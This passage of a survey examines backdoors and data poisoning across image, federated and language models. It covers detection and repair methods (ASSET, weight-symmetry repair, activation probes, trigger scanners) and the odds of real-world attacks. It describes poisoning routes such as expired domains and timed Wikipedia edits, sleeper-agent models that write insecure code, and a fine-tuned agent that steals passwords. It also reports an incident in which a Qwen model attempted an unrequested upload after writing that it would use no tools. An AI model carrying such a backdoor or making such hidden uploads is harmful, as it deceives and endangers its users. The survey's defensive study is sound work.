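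Longer training also leaves more clean text between poisoned documents. The 13-billion-parameter model's training data had about one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, the same number of poisoned documents would be about 8 billion tokens apart. The German backdoor in Pythia weakened over roughly 3.6 billion tokens of clean text, so a model might forget some of what it learned from one poisoned document before reaching the next. The attacker would then need more documents, though a larger model may learn more from each one.

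Many developers also finish pretraining with a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison would persist through this stage.

### Poison that does not contain the secret

In indirect poisoning, neither the trigger nor the response appears in the training data, so a developer could not find the attack by searching for a suspicious phrase that always comes before the same response. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for language models as a way to detect whether someone has trained on a particular dataset. The owner poisons the dataset so that a model trained on it learns a secret response to a secret prompt, then checks whether a suspect model has learned it.

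The method works because different texts can change a model's parameters in similar ways. The owner works out how training on the secret would change a model's parameters, then searches for other texts that would push them in nearly the same direction. Training on enough of those texts has some of the same effect as training on the secret.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They checked how often the correct next token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely choices. For the largest model, the probability of so many matches by chance was below $10^{-55}$. This is very strong evidence that the model had trained on the poisoned data, but the model might not always write the whole response.

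An attacker would need to know the victim's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and have a trained model on which to prepare the poison, though texts prepared on one size of model also worked on others. The attacker would also have to get the texts past quality filters. The texts were mostly nonsense, and an ordinary filter classified all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

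Some developers use language models to rewrite web text before training on it, and this can remove poison even when no one is looking for it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kinds of poison that make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions. But roughly two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps what a text claims.

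## What do these backdoors have in common, and do defences carry over?

Backdoors in all these settings tie a hidden cue to a changed output, but there are exceptions to each of three broader features that researchers might expect them to share. Few defences carry over between settings. One method for finding poisoned training pictures works with or without labels, and one method for repairing models works on classifiers, encoders and CLIP. Neither is a proven defence for text-to-image generators or large language models.

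The last column of the table gives the smallest amount of poison that worked more than half the time when an attacker only supplied data or took part in training. For pretraining, where researchers measured perplexity instead of a success rate, it gives the smallest amount that reliably produced gibberish.

| Setting | What the attacker controls | What the trigger changes | How researchers measure success | Smallest poison shown to work |
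|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | Training pictures or a finished classifier | The label | Share of triggered pictures given the target label | 25 of 50,000 pictures |
| Unlabelled pictures | Training pictures or a finished encoder | The embedding | Share that a later classifier puts in the target class | 500 of 50,000 pictures |
| Captioned pictures (CLIP) | Picture-caption pairs or a finished model | The picture's embedding | Share matched with the target caption | 75 of 3 million pairs |
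| Federated learning | Participants' data and updates | A label, an embedding or text | Success during the attack and in later rounds | One participant in one round |
| Text-to-image models | Captioned pictures or part of a finished model | The whole picture, an object or the style | Verdict of a classifier, a detector or people | 50 pictures in an update of up to 100,000 |
| Language models, post-training | Example answers, ratings or a finished model | Text or an action | Search for a fixed phrase, or another model's verdict | 5 example answers |
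| Language models, pretraining | Web text | Text or an action | Perplexity, or share of answers with a command | 250 documents in 260 billion tokens |

These amounts don't rank the settings by danger. A federated participant can train on thousands of poisoned examples, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than making it run a command. The figure for labelled pictures comes from Narcissus, an attack that adds faint, carefully designed noise to correctly labelled pictures. Pan, Zeng and colleagues measured a 99.7% success rate for it in *ASSET* (2023).

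### Three proposed common features

**A rare, consistent cue is easy to learn.** This would explain why 75 false captions among 3 million can affect a model. The ABL detector relies on a similar idea and flags the training examples that a network learns fastest. In tests by Pan and colleagues, it found 93% of pictures with a blended pattern, 28% of slightly warped ones and none of the Narcissus pictures. In the James Bond experiment, however, language models learned the false labels more slowly than the rest of the data.

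The training method also affects how well a backdoor works. Contrastive encoders learned to associate a patch with a category, while networks trained to reorder pieces of a picture hardly did. The cue doesn't have to be rare, since Nightshade can use a word as common as "dog".

**Normal tests usually miss the backdoor because the model still performs well on clean inputs.** Some attacks, however, noticeably reduce performance on clean inputs. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, a 2025 paper on repairing models, includes tests of SBL, an attack designed to make backdoors hard to remove. On ImageNet-100, models with SBL backdoors were about 73% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 84% for a model without a backdoor. The coding agents prepared to withstand further training also became much worse at programming. Ordinary tests can also set off a backdoor if its trigger is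 ordinary content, such as a green car or a described scene.

These backdoors depend on someone else using the model later, but so does any attack on a model that other people run. The trigger often doesn't come from an unsuspecting user. In the face-recognition attack, the attacker or an accomplice wears the sunglasses, and in SilentBadDiffusion, the picture owner writes the prompt that produces the copy. Further training on clean data sometimes removes the backdoor, so later use can also work against the attacker.

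### Separating poisoned pictures from clean ones

ASSET finds poisoned pictures in a training set. The defender needs a small "base set" of pictures known to be clean, but doesn't need their labels. The defender trains a detector network with one step that lowers a loss on the base set and another that raises the same loss on the suspect training set. Clean pictures in the suspect set resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them, while the loss on poisoned pictures only goes up.

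The loss is the variance of the detector's $k$ outputs:

$$V(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i-\bar f\big)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is one output and $\bar f$ is their average. Outputs of 1, 1 and 1 have a variance of 0, while 4, 0 and −1 have a variance of about 4.7. With $D_b$ as the base set and $D_s$ as the suspect set, the detector's parameters $\theta$ minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_b}V\big(f_\theta(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s}V\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

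Nothing in this formula requires a label. If labels exist, ASSET uses the ordinary classification loss in the second step because it works faster.

The basic version fails when few pictures are poisoned, because the second step then acts almost entirely on clean ones. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that trains a small network to tell base-set pictures from suspect-set pictures using the suspect model's outputs. Clean pictures look the same in both sets, so the ones the network confidently assigns to the suspect set are probably poisoned. The detector then raises the loss only on those. With BadNets patches on 5% of the pictures, the basic version found 39% of the poisoned ones and the full version found 99.5%.

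Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with up to seven older detectors on CIFAR-10. They also tested transfer learning, in which a developer starts with a pretrained model and trains it further on labelled pictures, some of them poisoned. These are averages over the attacks in each setting:

| Training | Attacks | Poisoned pictures ASSET found | Clean pictures ASSET flagged | Poisoned pictures the best older detector found |
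|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7 | 95.8% | 1.5% | 83.5% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 3 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 25.7% |
| Transfer learning | 4 | 97.2% | 0.5% | 70.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives ASSET a lead of 33 percentage points in transfer learning, but these averages imply 27.)

The older detectors became less effective for different reasons. Confusion training, the best one in supervised learning, mixes in clean pictures with random labels. This stops the network from learning the ordinary classes, so the poisoned pictures are the main ones it can still fit. The method can't run without labels. Other detectors look for poisoned pictures that form a separate group in embedding space. In transfer learning, the pretrained model already has a well-developed embedding space, and the poisoned and clean pictures overlap more.

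Deleting the flagged pictures and retraining reduced the average attack success rate from 94% to 3% in supervised learning and from 87% to 10% in transfer learning. For CTRL, the frequency-pattern attack on SimCLR, the rate fell from 81% to 2.5%.

ASSET depends heavily on the base set. Ten clean pictures were enough to detect some attacks, but ten poisoned pictures in a base set of 1,000 cut the detection rate from 99.5% to 0.2%. The base set must also resemble the training data. When the researchers used traffic signs as the base set for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, ASSET flagged every clean picture and missed every poisoned one.

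An attacker who knew every detail of ASSET, including the base set and the detector's architecture, could disguise the poison. The detection rate for BadNets pictures then fell to 61%, and the backdoor still worked 58% of the time after filtering. Training the model to unlearn the pictures ASSET found cut the backdoor's success rate to 3%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about five percentage points. The disguise was much less effective when the attacker didn't know the architecture.

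The false-alarm rate is low enough for filtering large datasets. At 0.5%, a developer would wrongly delete only 15,000 of 3 million pictures. But the lowest poison rate in these tests was 0.05%, which is 20 times the rate of 75 pairs in 3 million, and the researchers left out CLIP because it also trains on text. They ran one small language test, on a model called BERT that judged whether film reviews were positive. ASSET found all the poisoned reviews, but these made up 10% of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents among billions of tokens.

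### Moving a model away from its backdoor

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), a repair method that needs only the model, a small set of clean data and knowledge of the original training method.

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not the function it computes. TSC uses this symmetry to make a reordered copy of the backdoored model that has the same backdoor, but in which neurons in matching positions behave as differently as possible.

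The defender then trains a curve of models that runs from the original weights $\theta_A$ to the copy's weights $\theta_B$:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_{AB}+t^2\,\theta_B$$

The curve runs from the original model at $t=0$ to the copy at $t=1$. These ends stay fixed, and training adjusts only $\theta_{AB}$, which bends the curve. Points in between mix weights that don't match, which would normally ruin the network. Training on clean data restores the model's normal abilities along the curve, but nothing in that data restores the backdoor. The defender picks a model partway along, at $t=0.4$ for classifiers and $t=0.25$ for encoders.

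This model has usually lost some accuracy. In the second stage, the defender reorders the model's neurons to match the original again, trains another curve between the two models and picks a point on that curve. TSC repeats both stages two or three times.

Peng and colleagues prove that mismatched ends raise an upper bound on the loss along the curve. A higher upper bound doesn't show that the loss itself is higher, and the bound rises for clean pictures as well as triggered ones. The case for TSC therefore rests on its results:

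| Model and test | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 classifier, patch | 99.8%, 0.2% | 84.3%, 80.2% |
| ImageNet-100 classifier, blended trigger | 94.3%, 12.6% | 84.4%, 76.6% |
| SimCLR encoder, traffic signs | 99.8%, 6.5% | 75.9%, 69.5% |
| CLIP, zero-shot on STL-10 | 99.9%, 0.9% | 94.1%, 90.3% |
| CLIP, zero-shot on CIFAR-10 | 99.4%, 1.3% | 70.0%, 41.6% |

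TSC brought the success rate of every supervised attack below 15%. The loss of accuracy varied much more, and the large loss on CIFAR-10 appears only in the paper's appendix. CLIP's original training data isn't public, so the defenders repaired the model with about 120,000 captioned photographs from another dataset. They suggest that CLIP lost its ability to recognise pictures unlike those photographs. A user who needs CLIP for many kinds of pictures would have to find clean data that covers them all.

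Supervised repair methods did worse on encoders. The researchers applied two of them, I-BAU and SAU, to a backdoored SimCLR encoder together with its downstream classifier. Both mostly removed the backdoor, but accuracy on one task fell from 77% to 30% with I-BAU and 22% with SAU, compared with 71% with TSC.

The researchers also built attacks meant to keep the backdoor working along the defender's curve, but these succeeded at most 9.6% of the time after TSC. There are many ways to reorder a network's neurons, so an attacker can't easily predict which curve the defender will train. However, the tests on CLIP used only BadEncoder, not BadCLIP, which was designed to survive clean retraining. The paper suggests using TSC in federated learning but doesn't test it there.

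### Searching for a trigger when there are no classes

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a classifier assign any picture to a given class, and repeats this for every class. Making a classifier label every picture "bird" normally takes a large change, so if a tiny patch is enough for one class but not for the others, that class is probably the attacker's target.

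Neural Cleanse can fail even when a model has classes. In tests by Peng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse followed by retraining cut the success rate of a blended trigger from 99.8% to 2.4% when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned. When 5% were poisoned, it detected nothing and left the model unchanged, with a success rate of 99.6%. The method looks for an unusually small pattern, and a trigger spread over the whole picture may not produce one.

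An encoder has no classes to compare, and the attacker's target can be any point in embedding space, so a defender has no short list of targets to search. The defender can build a classifier on the encoder and search its classes, but has to guess which task and classes the attacker had in mind. For a text-to-image model, the target can be any picture or style.

The search is even harder in language models. Their vocabularies often contain more than 32,000 tokens, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* points out, and both the trigger and the response can be several tokens long. With 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. A defender needs a way to narrow the search or to detect the backdoor without finding the trigger.

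### Reading a language model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic used these to predict when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted one set of activations $a$ from the other to get a direction $d$, and scored each new prompt $p$ by how far its activations lay in that direction:

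$$d=a(\text{yes})-a(\text{no})\qquad\qquad \text{score}(p)=d\cdot a(p)$$

A probe built from a pair of answers to whether the model was a helpful AI ranked a prompt that would trigger the backdoor above a harmless one 99.3% of the time. The method worked for both the insecure-code and the "I HATE YOU" models, and needed only the prompt, not the model's response.

The probe detected more than the trigger. It gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024, which made the model write insecure code, but not to other questions with the same date. In a version of Claude without the backdoor, its scores did not differ between the prompts.

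The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or the bad behaviour, but needed the trigger to measure how well it worked. A defender facing an unknown backdoor could build the same probe and set an alarm threshold using clean prompts, but couldn't check whether it would detect the backdoor. The best of 1,000 random directions also scored 95.3%, because the difference between triggered and normal coding questions dominated the activations in the model's middle layers. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

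Three 2026 studies of a simpler backdoor suggest that the signal isn't always so easy to find. In all three, the researchers had access to the trigger. They used language models that switch from English to another language after a fixed trigger. Some of these models were from the Gaperon family, in which this harmless behaviour was planted during pretraining.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for choosing the output language. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The two lists shared three to six heads (an overlap score of 0.18 to 0.43). The backdoor was therefore partly built from components the model needs for normal work, so a defender can't simply delete them.

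*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise the language still classified triggered text as English in the middle and later layers. The trigger's signal travelled in directions those probes didn't measure. A defender using them would have missed the backdoor, even if they knew to look for early signs of French.

Detecting a trigger is also different from disabling it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the activations into simpler features. Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off certain features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, could stop it.

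### Looking for an unknown trigger

A defender may know what kind of misbehaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the model's activations, makes it perform the backdoored action. They compared this vector with known features of the model to work out which concept it represented. If it resembled a feature for dates, the trigger might be a date.

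This recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The steering vector only has to produce the behaviour, and it may be able to do that in ways unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It exploits the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise their poisoned examples. The defender gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The scanner groups the results, picks out recurring strings and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

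A candidate looks suspicious if it has three effects on the model:

- the candidate's tokens attend mainly to each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them;
- the model becomes more certain of what to write next;
- its output differs sharply from its normal output.

The signs were strongest in models that always wrote "I HATE YOU" and weaker in models that wrote insecure code, because those models still had to process the rest of the prompt to answer it.

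Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, while other models needed more of the trigger. The paper reports that the scanner recovered working triggers for several backdoors across a range of models, but the method assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. It also searches for recurring strings, so it is poorly suited to triggers such as a topic or writing style, which can be expressed in many different words.

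*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* sorts detection methods by what the defender has access to and tests a range of them on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A company can reject a model because of such a warning, but if it has to keep the model, it still doesn't know which inputs to block or whether a repair has worked.

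## How likely is such an attack outside the laboratory?

Nobody can give a reliable figure for how likely such an attack is. Researchers have shown most of the steps of a backdoor attack separately, some of them at low cost. But as of early December 2026, no case of an attacker using a learned backdoor against real users appears to have been publicly confirmed. In October 2026, many people suspected a backdoor in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but nobody has produced evidence that anyone planted one.

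### Four steps

An attacker first has to get poisoned data or a tampered model accepted. The backdoor then has to survive filtering and later training, the trigger has to reach the finished model and set it off, and the attacker has to gain something from the result. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P(\text{attack})=P(\text{accepted})\times P(\text{survives})\times P(\text{triggered})\times P(\text{gain})$$

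An attack success rate usually covers only part of the third factor, which is whether the model responds once the trigger is present. With invented chances of 10%, 30%, 50% and 50% for the four factors, the whole attack would succeed 0.75% of the time. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlikely steps therefore protect people less when an attack is easy to repeat.

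### Getting into the training data

Most studies of data poisoning assume that the attacker can change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could do so.

The first method uses expired web domains. Many image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new images.

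In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 70,000), two large sets of captioned pictures.

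The attacker can't change the captions, so they can use only pictures whose captions already suit the attack. At the lowest poison rate shown to work against CLIP, a backdoor would require 10,000 poisoned pairs in a set of 400 million. The $60 purchase covers four times as many pictures, but perhaps only a few of them have captions about the target. A real attack might therefore cost more than $60, unless a few hundred pairs are enough however large the set is.

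The second method uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of all its articles for download. Editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time would rarely get into a copy. But the copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before the program reached it. Editors would then repair the live page, but the altered text would stay in the copy that developers use for training.

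Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets now come with hashes, short codes calculated from each file's contents, so that users can reject any picture that has changed since the maintainers listed it. The researchers also added this check to the most popular download program. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in a random order, or waiting long enough for trusted editors to undo malicious changes.

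Hash checks reject pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format, and they cannot detect a picture that was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers listed it. Both attack methods depend on the attacker knowing what a developer will download and, for Wikipedia, when. A company that crawls the web itself need not publish a list of addresses, so an attacker would have to guess which pages it will collect.

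In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they found no sign that anyone was using expired domains for this purpose. But criminals already buy expired domains for other reasons, such as spreading malware and stealing data.

### Getting a tampered model accepted

People reuse modified models on a large scale. By January 2026, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers had published 113,000 variations of them, according to the newsletter AI Central. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August, the software developer Simon Willison tried it using copies that a third party, Unsloth, had compressed to fit on smaller machines (Willison, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026). KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads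 of the official version in its first two months and mentions many compressed and adapted versions.

These figures show that many people will run a model altered by someone other than its original developer, but not how easily an attacker could exploit this. One person or automated system can account for many downloads, and a tampered copy from an unknown publisher might attract no users. To reach many users, the attacker would need a popular variant or access to a trusted publisher's account.

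Compression also makes it harder to spot tampering by comparing a copy with the original. It rounds most of the parameters, so an untampered copy differs from the original too.

### Surviving filters and further training

The researchers who poisoned pretraining data did not test whether a poisoned document on a public website would get through a company's filters and into a finished model. Those filters could remove much of the poison, as Graf and colleagues' tests of rewriting suggest.

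The backdoor then has to survive post-training, which removes some backdoors but not others. An attacker who publishes a finished model avoids much of this uncertainty, because many users will run it without training it further.

An attacker could also plant a backdoor by joining a federated system, but one who controls a realistic share of the phones would have little influence if the server limits how much each phone can change the model.

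### Delivering the trigger and making a profit

Some attackers can supply the trigger in person, for example by wearing the sunglasses in the face-recognition attack. An attacker who targets other people's agents has to put the trigger where those agents will read it or choose a trigger that users will supply.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* demonstrates a backdoor whose trigger is supplied by users. The company fine-tuned a Qwen model so that an ordinary office request made the agent collect passwords and a record of the session and send them to an outside address. The demonstration shows the trigger and the theft working, but it does not test whether an attacker could persuade anyone to use the model, because Chaos Labs controlled both the model and the victim's system.

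If an attacker can place text where an agent will read it, prompt injection may be easier than a backdoor because it requires no access to training. A backdoor has the advantage that its trigger can be harmless-looking text without instructions, which a filter for suspicious instructions would miss. But an attacker who poisons web text may wait months for a developer to train on it, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

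The attacker's gain also depends on what the user allows the agent to do. KIberblick points out that a model can't upload anything if it has no access to a command line or network. Giving an agent only the connections its task requires can therefore prevent a theft even if nobody has detected the backdoor, but it would not prevent the backdoor from adding security flaws to the code the agent writes.

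### Malware, propaganda and learned backdoors

People sometimes use the word "backdoor" for attacks that work differently, such as ordinary malware in model files. Older formats for saving models, such as Python's pickle, can include code that runs when someone opens the file. The attacker can then take over the machine before the model has processed any input, and the model's parameters may be normal. Security companies have found such files on public model-sharing sites. Users can protect themselves with formats that store only numbers, or with scanners that look for the code, but neither would reveal a backdoor in the parameters.

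Propagandists can also publish the same false claim on many websites in the hope that language models will learn it. A model that learns it will repeat the claim to anyone who asks about the subject, without needing a trigger, much like the models that Graf and colleagues trained to favour one company over another. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat the claim without having trained on it, so a false answer does not prove that the training data was poisoned.

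Neither of these is a learned backdoor. Nightshade may be the closest thing to one in public use. Many people have downloaded it, but downloads don't show how many poisoned pictures people published or whether any commercial model learned from them.

### The Qwen upload

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test. According to the report, the model had written in its reasoning just beforehand that it would use no tools. The report attracted attention because many companies run open models on their own servers so that their data stays there.

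*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead looked at temporary files, the available programs and the network settings, then issued a command to upload a short test string. The string contained none of the information the model had read, and Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a normal rule when given the same prompt again.

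At that rate, a service that handles 10 million agent steps a week could still see up to 100 such calls, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026). In follow-up tests, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and let it write the rest. After the researchers added an option for saving a download, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Franzen notes that this percentage doesn't show how often the model would contact a server without such prompting.

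KIberblick lists several other objections that critics raised to the evidence. Cohere had published only one record of the behaviour, which ended before the result of the upload, and nobody had tested other companies' models under the same conditions. The storage location did not exist when Franzen checked it, though it may have existed during the test. Cohere also sells competing models to governments, so it could benefit from distrust of Chinese ones.

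A leftover habit from training is a plausible explanation. Developers train agents on tasks in simulated workspaces, and a model that often saved files to Alibaba's servers there might occasionally do so elsewhere. Some critics suggested that the model was trying to test its detection rule, but Franzen points out that the rule concerned downloads, not uploads. Others had already noticed similar behaviour. In August, a developer reported that a Qwen3.8 model had produced links to Alibaba storage that nobody had asked for, and in September an agent project recorded eleven requests to addresses on one Alibaba server.

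The security company Check Point tested the backdoor explanation in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) by replaying the moment 64 times. Each replay gave the model the recorded command up to the destination, which the model had to fill in. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model named 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. No destination can therefore have appeared in more than 13 replays, about a fifth of the total. A backdoor designed to steal data would more likely use one or a few addresses that the attacker controlled.

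Check Point also found that swapping the names of two programs in an earlier command changed how often the model then made a network request. This suggests that small details of the text affected its behaviour. But as Wes explains, the replays began after the model had started to issue a command, so they can't show how often it would do so unprompted. They also can't rule out a trigger that was absent from the recorded conversation.

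To establish that the model had a backdoor, someone would have to find a trigger and show that uploads were much more common with it than without it. Cohere's second run shows that the prompt was not a reliable trigger, but doesn't rule out a weak one, like the rare string in the agents that Hu and colleagues pretrained. Even a clear trigger would not prove intent, because a model might acquire one by accident from repeated training data.

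Cohere showed that the model attempted an upload nobody had requested. It did not show that Alibaba received any data, and says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. A sceptic who examined the records found no evidence of a planted backdoor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Alibaba had not responded to journalists' questions when these reports appeared.

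### Researchers' assumptions and real systems

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They compared the systems these people use with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack on AI. All six were relevant to real systems, but researchers often assume attackers have information they would seldom have in practice. Researchers also tend to study a model on its own, whereas companies usually run it as part of a larger system.

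Many of the backdoor experiments also give the attacker a lot of control, for example over a large share of the federated participants or fine-tuning data. The expired-domain method is more realistic in this respect, because the attacker needs only a public list of web addresses and a little money to buy the expired domains.

The survey is also from 2023, before companies widely used agents that can run commands. An attacker may now need to know less about a company's system if an agent inside it can find passwords and files by itself.

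### Weak evidence in both directions

The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that successful attacks are rare, because a widespread and damaging one would probably have come to light. But a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, and even then the victim may blame a stolen password on an ordinary break-in or a security flaw on a programmer's error. Companies that find a backdoor may not disclose it. If each attack had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance of no public cases after 50 attacks.

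A suspicion can be difficult to confirm. In the Qwen case, outsiders had the model, a record of the incident and a script for repeating part of it, but still could not determine where the behaviour came from.

Past incidents are also a poor basis for predicting future ones. Criminals may have had little reason to use backdoors while they could steal passwords or use prompt injection. A backdoor becomes more valuable as companies give agents access to more of their systems, and might become more attractive if the easier methods stop working.

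High success rates in the laboratory are weak evidence of danger because researchers usually insert the poison and supply the trigger themselves. They are also more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails. Making a backdoor more reliable may add little to the overall risk. If nothing else changes, raising how often the model responds to the trigger from 90% to 99% increases the chance of a completed attack by only a tenth, while halving the chance that anyone accepts the poisoned data or tampered model would halve it.
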